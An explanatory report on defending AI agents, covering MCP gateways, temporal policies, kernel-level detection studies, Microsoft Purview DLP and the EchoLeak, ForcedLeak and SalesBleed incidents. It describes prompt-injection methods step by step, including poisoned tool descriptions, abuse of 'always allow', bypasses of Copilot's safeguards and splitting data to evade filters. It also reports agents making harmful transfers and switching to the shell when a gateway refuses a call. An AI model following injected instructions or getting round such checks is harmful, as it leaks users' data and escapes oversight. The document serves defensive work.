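**Stored tool lists.** A client may now store a server's list of tools for as long as the server permits, according to Model Context Protocol. If an administrator withdraws a poisoned tool, the gateway can block calls to it at once, but the tool's description may stay in the model's context and can still do harm until the stored copy expires. The malicious server sets the expiry time, but a gateway could limit the danger by shortening it in the lists it passes on.

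**Logging.** MCP's own logging feature is deprecated but will keep working for at least a year. Its loss matters little for security because it relied on servers to report their own activity, and a server like `postmark-mcp` would have been very unlikely to report its copying. A gateway's log is more reliable, and companies can combine it with records from other software through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting this data.

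Gateways may have to handle both the old and new formats for some time. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published on the day of the release, said the company was still rolling out support across its products.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

An agent's calls can each satisfy the policy and still cause harm together, with or without an attacker. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), another copy of an AWS post, gives three examples. An agent looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to it. Another gets stuck in a loop and places dozens of trades, far beyond the risk limit. A third approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

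AWS addresses this by letting rules refer to earlier calls. Customers write these rules, which AWS calls temporal policies, in Dogwood, a separate language that also accepts every valid Cedar rule. The gateway records each call in a session, and a rule can require that a certain call was made earlier, or can limit a count or a running total. One of AWS's sample rules permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour. That rule would have stopped the transfer to the invented account number.

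Because MCP no longer has sessions, AWS uses its own session ID, sent in a separate header. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies this ID and that a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore applies only within one session.

The same weakness affects the last rule in the example policy. If the agent reads a private repository and the software around it then starts a new session, the gateway has no record of the read and allows the write, even though the private data may still be in the model's context. A rule that requires an earlier approval is safer because a new session contains no approval, so the gateway blocks the call. Developers should set the session ID in ordinary code, where the model can't change it, and keep the same ID for the whole conversation.

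Temporal rules have other costs:

- A rule can look back 24 hours at most, so a patient attacker can wait.
- Adding or changing a temporal rule ends all open sessions, and agents have to start again with an empty history.
- Agents often send several calls at once. A rule that looks for a completed earlier call can fail if that call is still running, a problem that InfoQ (2026) compares to familiar ones in distributed systems.
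- AWS's tools for proving properties of Cedar rules do not work on temporal conditions, according to InfoQ.

Such rules can also block harmless actions. The example policy would stop a developer's agent from correcting a typo in public documentation if the agent had read any private file earlier in the session. And someone has to identify a dangerous sequence before writing a rule against it, although a scanner that looks for tool chains, such as SCAN-MCP, could suggest some.

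### Calls that never reach the gateway

A policy applies only to traffic that passes through the gateway, as AWS acknowledges. Local servers and an agent's built-in tools usually bypass it. Coding agents can typically read files and run shell commands without an MCP server, so they could upload a private file without making an MCP call. If the gateway refuses a call, the agent may try the shell instead.

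A gateway may receive only the last call in an attack. For one attack in a test of seven MCP clients, described in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that added two numbers and had an extra field for a note. Its poisoned description got the agent to read files containing login details and copy them into the note. If an agent reads the files with a built-in tool, the gateway receives only the final call, with two numbers and a long note. Searching the arguments for passwords and keys might still catch the attack, but a rule that checked only the tool's name would not.

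InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need enforcement beyond the gateway for reasons like these, and also to run the tools themselves safely. Sandboxes can limit what a local program reaches, and monitoring its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, can record what it does.

### Seven clients against four poisoned tools

If no gateway stops an attack, the client or the model may still stop it. Huang and colleagues tested this in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. One was designed to steal files, as described above. The others were designed to record the user's activity, display a disguised link to a hostile website, or get the agent to download and run a script. "Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

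| Client | Model | Stealing files | Recording activity | Disguised link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, by default | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
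| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

The clients prevented 16 of the 28 attacks, and five attacks succeeded fully. No client was safe against all four tools. Five of the seven clients did not check tool definitions for hostile text, and the other two checked them only partly.

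Much of the protection came from the models refusing to take part. Refusals prevented the file theft in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, and they account for four of the safe results for the script. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the disguised link only because they run in a text terminal that could not display one.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test cannot establish this because Cursor, which did worst, ran on its default mix of models, while most of the others ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor and Cline ran the script only when the user explicitly told them to, so those two failures are less alarming than they look in the table.

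An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, found much weaker resistance. According to Huang and colleagues, poisoned tools succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases against OpenAI's o1-mini, one of 20 models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. The tests differ too much to show how far models improved between them, and AI companies have since released several newer generations.

Dhamsania cites a more alarming figure from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose attacks on an agent connected to five servers succeeded 78.3% of the time. Dhamsania does not name the model or describe the attacks, so the figure is hard to apply to any particular product.

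### Asking the user

The last safeguard is a person who approves each call. This fails if the person cannot see what they are approving. In the seven-client test, Claude Desktop's approval window contained all the arguments, but the user had to scroll sideways to read the long ones, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. People who approve dozens of harmless calls a day also stop reading them.

Many clients therefore offer an "always allow" button, but OX Security showed that a malicious server can exploit it to obtain sensitive files. Muncaster reports that its researchers connected such a server to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the old Haiku 3.5 model. The server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file, such as one containing passwords and keys, and received it without further approval.

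Anthropic replied, in OX's paraphrase, that this behavior matches the documentation for "always allow". It added that a model's ability to detect malicious content is a best-effort heuristic and "not a security boundary". A newer model might well have refused the second request, but by Anthropic's account users should not rely on that.

Anthropic is right that the product worked as documented. But a user who has just approved one harmless file probably isn't thinking of every other file on the machine. An approval limited to one folder would better match the user's intention. A gateway policy can also set limits that no approval can override, such as a ban on reading files that contain passwords, but only for calls that pass through the gateway.

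The July revision of MCP gives servers a new way to prompt the user during a call. The database company Supabase plans to use it to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data. This should catch some of an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a malicious server, which can skip the prompt.

### Where defences are thin

*MCP-DPT* compares 13 defences with 49 types of attack. It assigns each attack to the part of an MCP system that could stop it earliest. For each part, it then records the share of attacks that each defence covers.

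| Part of the system | Highest coverage | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |
| Server and tool execution | 50% | MCP Guardian, ToolHive |
| Network transport | 50% | Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway |
| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard |
| Host application | 38% | Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway |
| Client | 36% | MCP Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP |

These are the best results in each row, and most products do far worse. Ten of the 13 cover no network transport attacks. This gap is less serious than it sounds because the study counts only products made for MCP, and ordinary TLS encryption already prevents much tampering with messages sent to a remote server. The transport category also has only four attacks, so each one counts for 25%.

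The weak coverage of host applications is more worrying. The host determines which tools the model can use and when to ask the user, and it runs the built-in tools that a gateway cannot monitor. Even the best product covers little more than a third of the attacks on the host.

All the percentages are judgements about what a product's design could stop, not measurements of what it does stop. Some also conflict. In the summary table, ToolHive covers every supply-chain attack, but in the detailed table it covers none, and the abstract describes the supply chain as underdefended.

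None of the 13 products covers what *MCP-DPT* calls control-flow hijacking, in which hostile text redirects an agent's sequence of calls. AWS's temporal policies, which are not among the 13, can block some of these sequences if a company has written a rule for them.

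## An Amazon experiment: watching tools at the operating-system level

A gateway's log doesn't show what a server does between receiving a call and answering it, but the operating system can record this if the server runs on the company's own machines. In a September 2026 paper, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, researchers from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services measured how much these records help detect attacks.

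### What a system call records

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

Suppose a tool is meant to report the state of a code repository, but somebody has altered it to steal passwords. The agent calls the tool and gets an ordinary report back. Meanwhile the kernel handles these system calls, simplified from a log in the study:

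```
openat   /home/user/.aws/credentials
read     412 bytes
connect  203.0.113.42, port 443
sendto   512 bytes
```

The server can leave the theft out of its reply, but it cannot read the file without the kernel.

Monitoring the agent's own tool calls would not fill this gap. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes an experimental tool that checks a coding agent's calls before they run. If the agent writes a program and starts it, Prempti can check the command that starts the program, but not what the program then does.

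There are also a great many system calls. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded coding agents for the security company Sysdig. In one ten-second session, the developer received a single response while the kernel logged 64 program starts.

The log omits a remote server's system calls, because the server makes them on its operator's computers, where the customer cannot record them. It also omits the content of any data that a program encrypts before sending, though it shows the destination and the number of bytes. System-call monitoring would therefore almost certainly have missed the hidden recipient in `postmark-mcp`. *AgentSight* (2025) monitors system calls and also intercepts encrypted traffic, which could in principle expose the extra recipient, but a person or program would still have to recognise it as wrong.

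### Recording 4,047 sessions

The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, in Claude Code. Each session ran in a fresh container, where the Linux utility `strace` logged 15 kinds of system call, about 3,500 calls per session on average. The researchers also saved the tool definitions and the full transcript. They call the dataset Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE).

ACE has 17 threat models, each combining an attack with a way to deliver it. For about half the sessions, the researchers took 31 real third-party MCP servers and made malicious changes to them by hand to imitate a hijacked package. In the others, the attack came through a file, a web page, the agent's stored memory, a retrieved document or the user's own request. All the passwords were fake, and the lab intercepted outgoing traffic.

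The researchers counted a session as malicious only if the recorded evidence confirmed that the attack had taken effect, which happened in 1,358 sessions. Another 1,225 contained no attack. In 1,002 more, the malicious material was present but the agent never used it, and the researchers counted these as harmless. They left out 396 ambiguous sessions. Three of the threat models produced no malicious sessions because the agent refused every time.

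### Ten detectors and three kinds of evidence

The study compared ten detectors. Two used decision trees, two were pretrained models for tables of numbers, three were general language models acting as judges, and three were smaller language models that the researchers trained for this task. Each detector used application evidence (the definitions and transcript), kernel evidence (the system calls), or both.

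The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible alarm threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

These are the results for one detector of each type on families of attack that the researchers had kept out of its training data or examples:

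| Detector | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained table model) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B (general language model) | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (trained for the task) | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Seven of the ten detectors did best on these unfamiliar attacks with both kinds of evidence, and the other three with kernel evidence alone. On familiar attacks, all ten did best with both kinds.

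The top score, Llama's 0.922, probably overstates how well the model would do elsewhere. The summaries of the system calls included network addresses and the names of temporary files, and the planted attacks sent data to addresses reserved for documentation and testing. When the researchers hid these details and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. Some of the drop comes from losing useful information, since a strange address is a fair reason for suspicion, but some may come from losing clues that exist only in this dataset.

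The labels also favour kernel evidence, because 70 of the 141 attack designs counted as successful only if the system calls showed success. The researchers rescored the detectors on 239 malicious sessions where application evidence played the main part. On unfamiliar attacks, the three small language models and both table models still did better with kernel evidence than with application evidence, so the labelling does not explain the whole advantage.

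A further test used 592 sessions with a different agent, Mistral's Devstral 2 running in a small program the researchers wrote. The detectors had examples of the same attack families from the first agent. With the same evidence as in their best results above, XGBoost scored 0.842, Llama 0.849 and Qwen3-80B 0.998, but TabPFN dropped to 0.662. TabPFN had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates but the new agent often did not. A company that switches agents would need to test its detector again.

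### Attacks that only one record reveals

The best kind of evidence depends on the attack. The next table averages all ten detectors on familiar attacks:

| Attack | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data by writing it to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with audit logs | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Altering a tool's input schema | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
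| Planting text in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first attack, a tool reads passwords and writes them to a log, and neither step appears in the transcript. Planted text does show up in the transcript, because it changes what the agent reads and writes, but it doesn't cause unusual system calls. The result for audit logs is uncertain because it rests on only 11 malicious sessions.

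Three classes of attack leave no trace in either record: false information in a tool's results, signals hidden in the timing between calls, and messages hidden in blank space.

Even where system calls help, a simple limit on activity would miss most attacks. The median malicious session started seven programs, the same as the median harmless one. The big differences are at the extremes, where the top 1% of malicious sessions each started at least 23,453 programs, compared with at least 63 for the top 1% of harmless sessions.

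### Cisco's scanner and Falco on the same sessions

The researchers also tested two tools that a company could install today. One was Cisco's scanner, which they ran using only its pattern rules on the tool definitions from the sessions with MCP servers. It flagged malicious sessions no more often than harmless ones. It flagged 116 of 731 malicious sessions (15.9% recall) and about 186 of 1,140 harmless ones (a 16.3% false-positive rate).

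Part of the reason is that 52 of the 82 malicious server versions had unchanged definitions, and many of the others used wording that the rules did not cover. The researchers did not switch on the scanner's language-model judge or test the mode that examines source code.

The false-positive rate is also a little unfair to Cisco. The harmless group includes sessions in which a tampered server was running but the agent never used the tampered tool. Any poisoned definition the scanner flagged in those sessions counted as a false alarm, even though the server had been tampered with.

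Falco, an open-source program that compares system calls with a list of rules, failed in the opposite way. At least one of its default rules matched in every session, so it had 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate. The rules flag starting a shell, reading certain system files and creating hidden files. These actions are often suspicious on a web server, but Claude Code does all three in normal use. Counting the matching rules helped very little, with an AUROC of about 0.57.

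In March 2026, Sysdig, whose products use Falco, released better rules for agents to its paying customers. These rules cover narrow behaviours, such as another program reading the agent's saved access tokens, or somebody starting the agent with its safety controls off. Hernández and Lo Prete say Sysdig tuned the rules on production systems, but they give no error rates.

The detectors trained on ACE did far better than either tool. On the sessions with MCP servers, XGBoost with both kinds of evidence had 92.2% recall at a 3.8% false-positive rate, and Llama with kernel evidence had 98.1% recall at 2.6%. But these were familiar attacks, so the figures are close to a best case.

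### About 1,000 false alarms for nine or ten real ones

Those error rates look good mainly because malicious sessions are so common in the test. About 94% of XGBoost's alarms were correct, but 39% of the test sessions were malicious. In a real company, attacks are rare, so false alarms far outnumber real ones, as they did with the 10 leaks among 100,000 tool calls.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

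```
real alarms:   10 × 0.95     =    9.5
false alarms:  99,990 × 0.01 =  999.9

share of alarms that are real:
9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) = 0.9%
```

About one alarm in 106 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company spends 84 hours to find nine or ten attacks. Perfect recall would catch half an attack more on average and remove no false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove 900 false alarms.

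This is an old problem in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson believed staff would soon learn to ignore a detector if half its alarms were false.

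In the example with 10 malicious sessions, half the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate were about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless sessions. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* cannot show whether any detector has a rate that low, because its comparison included only 1,140 harmless sessions. A single false alarm in that sample would give a rate of 0.09%, about nine times too high.

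Stricter thresholds also lowered recall. When the researchers allowed at most 1% false positives, XGBoost caught 86.2% of the malicious sessions, TabPFN 85.6% and Llama 82.2%. Qwen3-80B caught 0.7%, because it gave so many sessions the same score that no threshold could separate them. The researchers chose these thresholds using the test sessions themselves, which a company cannot do with future attacks.

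A detector with this many false alarms can still be useful if nobody has to investigate each one. A company could use the scores to decide which sessions to examine first, or monitor only agents that handle both text from strangers and valuable data, since attacks on those agents should be more common. Automatic blocking is much harder to justify because every false alarm would interrupt a legitimate session.

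### From containers to ordinary computers

The researchers planted all the attacks in ACE, and none came from an adversary trying to evade these detectors. Half the sessions lasted under nine seconds, while current agents can work for hours. The researchers saved the tool definitions only once, at the start, so the application evidence would miss a mid-session change like the one in the Deadbugz campaign.

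Running each session in its own container let the study tell which system calls belonged to which agent, which is much harder in other setups. In a check with 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events went to the wrong log. The study excludes agents inside code editors and desktop applications, agents that were already running when recording began, and agents that share a machine without this kind of separation, so it leaves out much of how developers use agents.

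Newer systems try to work without the container. *AgentLoupe* (2026) creates a label in the kernel when a program sends a prompt to a language model, and the label follows the resources the agent touches. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks the processes and files of agents that run directly on a computer. Both help establish which agent took an action, but a company still has to decide whether the action was harmful.

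The detectors in the ACE study also evaluate a session only after it has ended, when data may already have been stolen. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a system that intervenes earlier. Argus records the user's request, compares the agent's system calls with that request, and stops a process that does something the request does not justify. The agent gets an explanation and can try another approach.

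| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus, including those the models themselves refused. About 45% failed without Argus. The test had only 43 harmless tasks, so the true false-positive rate could be several per cent even in the two cases where the measured rate was 0%.

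Argus did best against attacks that ran unexpected commands or stole passwords. It was much weaker when the hostile instructions came in ordinary files, search results or web pages, because those attacks used the same file reads and web requests as legitimate work. For every model except Claude Opus 4.7, only 20% to 46.7% of them failed.

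## Microsoft Purview and Copilot: data-loss prevention applied to agents

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software avoids part of the trouble Argus had with attacks that looked like ordinary work, because it checks the data itself. If a customer's card number is about to leave the company, the check is the same whether an attacker, a software fault or a careless employee caused it.

Microsoft sells data-loss prevention (DLP) as part of Purview, its data security and compliance suite. Companies can use Purview to restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft applications. Copilot can search all the mail and files its user can access, so a mistake can expose a lot of data.

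### How DLP recognises data

**Patterns with checksums** find data that has a fixed format. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, but so do plenty of order and tracking numbers. To tell them apart, DLP software uses the last digit of a card number, which card issuers calculate from the others with the Luhn formula. The software doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10. Here is the sum for 4111 1111 1111 1111, a standard test number for Visa cards:

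```
doubled digits:  8 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22
other digits:    1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 =  8
total:           22 + 8 = 30, a multiple of 10
```

One in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so many products look for supporting words nearby, such as "card" or "expires".

**Exact matching** compares text with a table of real records. For example, the company exports its customers' names and card numbers, and the DLP product stores a hash of each value. It then hashes the values it finds in outgoing text and looks them up in the table. This causes fewer false alarms, because an order number that happens to pass the Luhn check won't match, but it misses the data of customers who joined after the last export.

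**Document fingerprints** recognise a document by its wording. The software typically hashes many short, overlapping pieces of the text and counts how many appear in an outgoing document. This works well for contracts and standard forms, and tolerates small edits.

**Sensitivity labels** are tags, such as "Confidential", that a person or an automatic rule adds to a file or email. Software can enforce a rule about labelled files without reading their contents, but the rule will miss sensitive files that are unlabelled or mislabelled.

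### One customer record, sent four ways

Suppose a company keeps this invented record in a file labelled "Confidential". The company has fingerprinted the completed form, and its protected table contains the customer's name and card number.

```
CUSTOMER COMPLAINT FORM
Name:       Ines Moreau
Card:       4111 1111 1111 1111
Complaint:  I was charged twice for my order of 3 May.
```

An agent reads the file and passes the information to an outside service. Whether DLP software catches this depends on what the agent does to the text first:

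| What the agent does | Pattern with checksum | Exact match | Fingerprint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the text into a tool call | Matches | Matches | Matches | Usually lost |
| Reformats it | Matches | Matches | Usually lost | Lost |
| Summarises it | Lost | Lost for the card number | Lost | Lost |
| Splits the card number across two calls | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The sensitivity label is usually lost first because it is attached to the file, and the agent sends only text. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* says that labels do not apply directly to Copilot's prompts or responses. Whether a new document gets a label depends on the application that creates it.

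Next, the agent might turn the record into a line of structured data:

```json
{"client": "Ines Moreau", "card": "4111-1111-1111-1111"}
```

Almost none of the form's wording is left, so the fingerprint no longer matches. The pattern and the exact match still work if the software ignores spaces and hyphens. Both would fail if the agent wrote the digits as words or encoded them.

A summary might read "Ines Moreau says we charged her Visa card ending in 1111 twice." It omits the full card number, so neither a pattern match nor an exact match on that number would detect it. No one can buy anything with those four digits, but a private complaint has still left the company. A rule that blocked every message containing a customer's name would catch the summary, but it would also block a lot of ordinary business mail.

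In the last case, the agent sends eight digits of a card number in one call and the other eight in the next. Neither half is a valid card number, but whoever receives both can join them. A gateway that stored earlier calls could in principle join them too, though matching the pieces would involve guesswork.

An attacker might ask for these changes, but much ordinary use of agents also involves reformatting and summarising. Agents can also leak information in images. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reported that AI agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots in public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Software that searches only text would not detect the information in these screenshots.

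### What Purview covers in late 2026

Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, as of April 2026, describes two kinds of check. One searches the text a user types into a prompt for "sensitive information types", such as card, passport and social security numbers. If it finds one, Copilot can either refuse to answer or answer from the company's own data without searching the web. The other check stops Copilot from reading the contents of files and emails that have certain sensitivity labels. Copilot may still list them as sources, so a revealing file name could remain visible.

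Both checks have gaps, and Microsoft has announced plans to close several. In *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, a review of Purview's changes published on 1 December, Hoitingh (2026) expects most of the new features to enter public preview in January 2027. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) gives the same month for a control in Copilot Cowork, the version of Copilot that carries out long tasks across several applications.

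| Where the sensitive data is | Coverage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Text typed into a Copilot prompt | Checked for sensitive information types |
| Labelled file in SharePoint or OneDrive | Excluded by its label |
| Labelled email | Excluded if sent on or after 1 January 2025 |
| Calendar invitation | Not covered |
| File uploaded with a prompt | Not scanned; preview announced |
| Unlabelled file or email | Not excluded; control for Cowork planned |
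| Prompts and tool calls of agents on employees' computers | DLP announced; preview expected in January |

Purview can block a prompt if an employee types the card number from the complaint form into it, and it can keep the form's contents out of Copilot's answer if Copilot finds the labelled form in SharePoint. Neither check applies if the employee uploads the same form with a prompt, or if a colleague has saved an unlabelled copy.

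The planned Cowork control would help with unlabelled copies, but only if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. Companies will also have to repeat their tests, because Microsoft is revising its built-in information types and existing rules may start to match different content. Hoitingh warns that this could cause unexpected blocks and new gaps.

Coverage of agents is less consistent. The Copilot checks extend to Copilot's prebuilt agents, and Hoitingh's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) reported in November that DLP was expanding to Cowork. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* describes rules for agents in Agent 365, the company's system for managing agents. Microsoft (2026) planned to preview prompt checks from mid-May for agents that customers build in Foundry, its development platform.

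Microsoft also planned to build Purview's controls into its Agent Framework so that developers could apply them inside their own agents, but it paused the rollout on 19 October without giving a new date (Microsoft, 2026).

None of the checks in the Copilot documentation inspects an MCP call. Their conditions cover labels and typed text, but not a tool's arguments or results. Agent 365 does record some tool use. According to Microsoft (2026), administrators can see which tools an agent called on supported platforms and whether it succeeded. But this record does not stop an agent from sending a card number through `send_email`.

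The DLP for local agents that Microsoft announced in November should come closer. Until that product is available and customers have tried it, a company that wants to check the contents of MCP calls probably needs a gateway that can do so. Hoitingh advises companies to decide now which types of data must never leave through a prompt or a tool call.

Microsoft's documentation gives no recall or false-positive rate for the Copilot checks. A company can measure both by inventing records and submitting each one verbatim, reformatted, summarised and split into parts, along with plenty of harmless text to count false alarms. Running the same test on rival products, such as those from Nightfall and Palo Alto Networks, would allow a fair comparison.

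### EchoLeak: one email that could make Copilot leak data

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot. An outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email, and the employee did not have to open it or click on anything.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which ran in four stages:

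1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put private data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's application tried to load the image automatically, and the request delivered the data to the attacker.

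Microsoft had safeguards against this kind of attack, and three of them failed. A classifier was supposed to detect hostile instructions, but the researchers worded the email as if it were meant for the employee, and it passed. Another safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. The third allowed images only from approved domains. One of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data reached the attacker through Teams.

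The first two safeguards failed because the software did not recognize a hostile email or an outside link. Copilot correctly enforced the third, a list of approved domains, but the list did not restrict what an approved service could do with a request. To Aim's knowledge, customers could not have prevented the attack with any administrator setting.

The current label policy could limit the damage from a similar flaw, since Copilot can't leak the contents of a file it hasn't read. The policy would not protect unlabelled mail.

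Aim reported the problem in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and any links in the missed format from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in general use. The only known theft was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

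These repairs closed particular routes, but Copilot still reads strangers' emails and private files together. Ravia argues that text from outside a company should not be able to direct what an assistant does with data from inside it. Aim had a commercial interest in this argument, having developed a product to enforce such a rule. The argument is still sound, because a rule based on where text came from does not have to recognise every new wording the way a filter does.

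### Confidential mail in two folders

The second Copilot failure involved no attacker. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although they had set DLP policies to prevent this.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes from Microsoft's notice, CW1226324, which the site received as an affected customer. Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued the notice on 3 February.

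The emails had the right labels and the policy covered them, but Copilot did not apply the policy in those two folders. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, and it expected to finish by its next update on 24 February. Office365ITPros asked for a full report on the cause, including whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change.

The harm was probably small, since Copilot showed people emails they had written themselves and nobody gained access to a colleague's mailbox. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. The NHS said the emails stayed with their authors and the fault had exposed no patient information, as GMX reported.

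Microsoft's statement, quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, went further and said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That is fair for the access controls, but for at least three weeks Copilot did not follow the data protection policy that customers had set to keep these emails out of it.

A simple test would have found the fault. Office365ITPros sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. Office365ITPros already had the fix by then, so the test shows only that the policy worked after the fix. A company could keep a labelled test message in every mail folder and ask Copilot about each one regularly, especially after Microsoft updates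 the product. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so testers should wait that long before concluding that a rule has failed.

### The same weakness at Salesforce

Salesforce, which makes customer and sales management software, has had leaks similar to EchoLeak in Agentforce, its AI agent system. The security company Noma disclosed the first, ForcedLeak, in September 2025. Aim's Itay Ravia told The Hacker News (2025) that it was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

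Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce responded with Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from sending output to unapproved web addresses. The company also had to re-secure an expired domain.

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs bypassed Trusted URLs with an attack called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the attacker put instructions in a public web form for potential customers, and Salesforce stored the submission as an ordinary sales record. When an agent later processed the record, it followed the instructions and looked up company names and deal sizes. The data then left through DNS lookups. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything.

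Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August.

SalesBleed closely resembles EchoLeak. In both, a stranger's text reached an agent with access to private data, and the control on outgoing addresses did not cover every route. SalesBleed has little in common with the Copilot mail fault, in which the policy covered the emails but the software failed to apply it. Zenity notes that its researchers asked only for company names and deal sizes, but that the agent could have retrieved anything its query tool could access, typically including accounts and contacts. Narrower permissions would therefore have reduced the damage even if the bypass still worked.

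### Limiting where an agent can send data

Egress control is a cruder defence, but it does not need to recognise sensitive data because it limits the agent to a list of approved destinations. The agent cannot send Ines Moreau's record to an unapproved address, whether it copies the record, summarises it or splits it in two.

The GitHub leak required what the software developer Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. For an email assistant, the last of these is often the easiest to remove. The assistant has to read private mail to be useful, and much of that mail comes from strangers, but it may not need to contact arbitrary websites.

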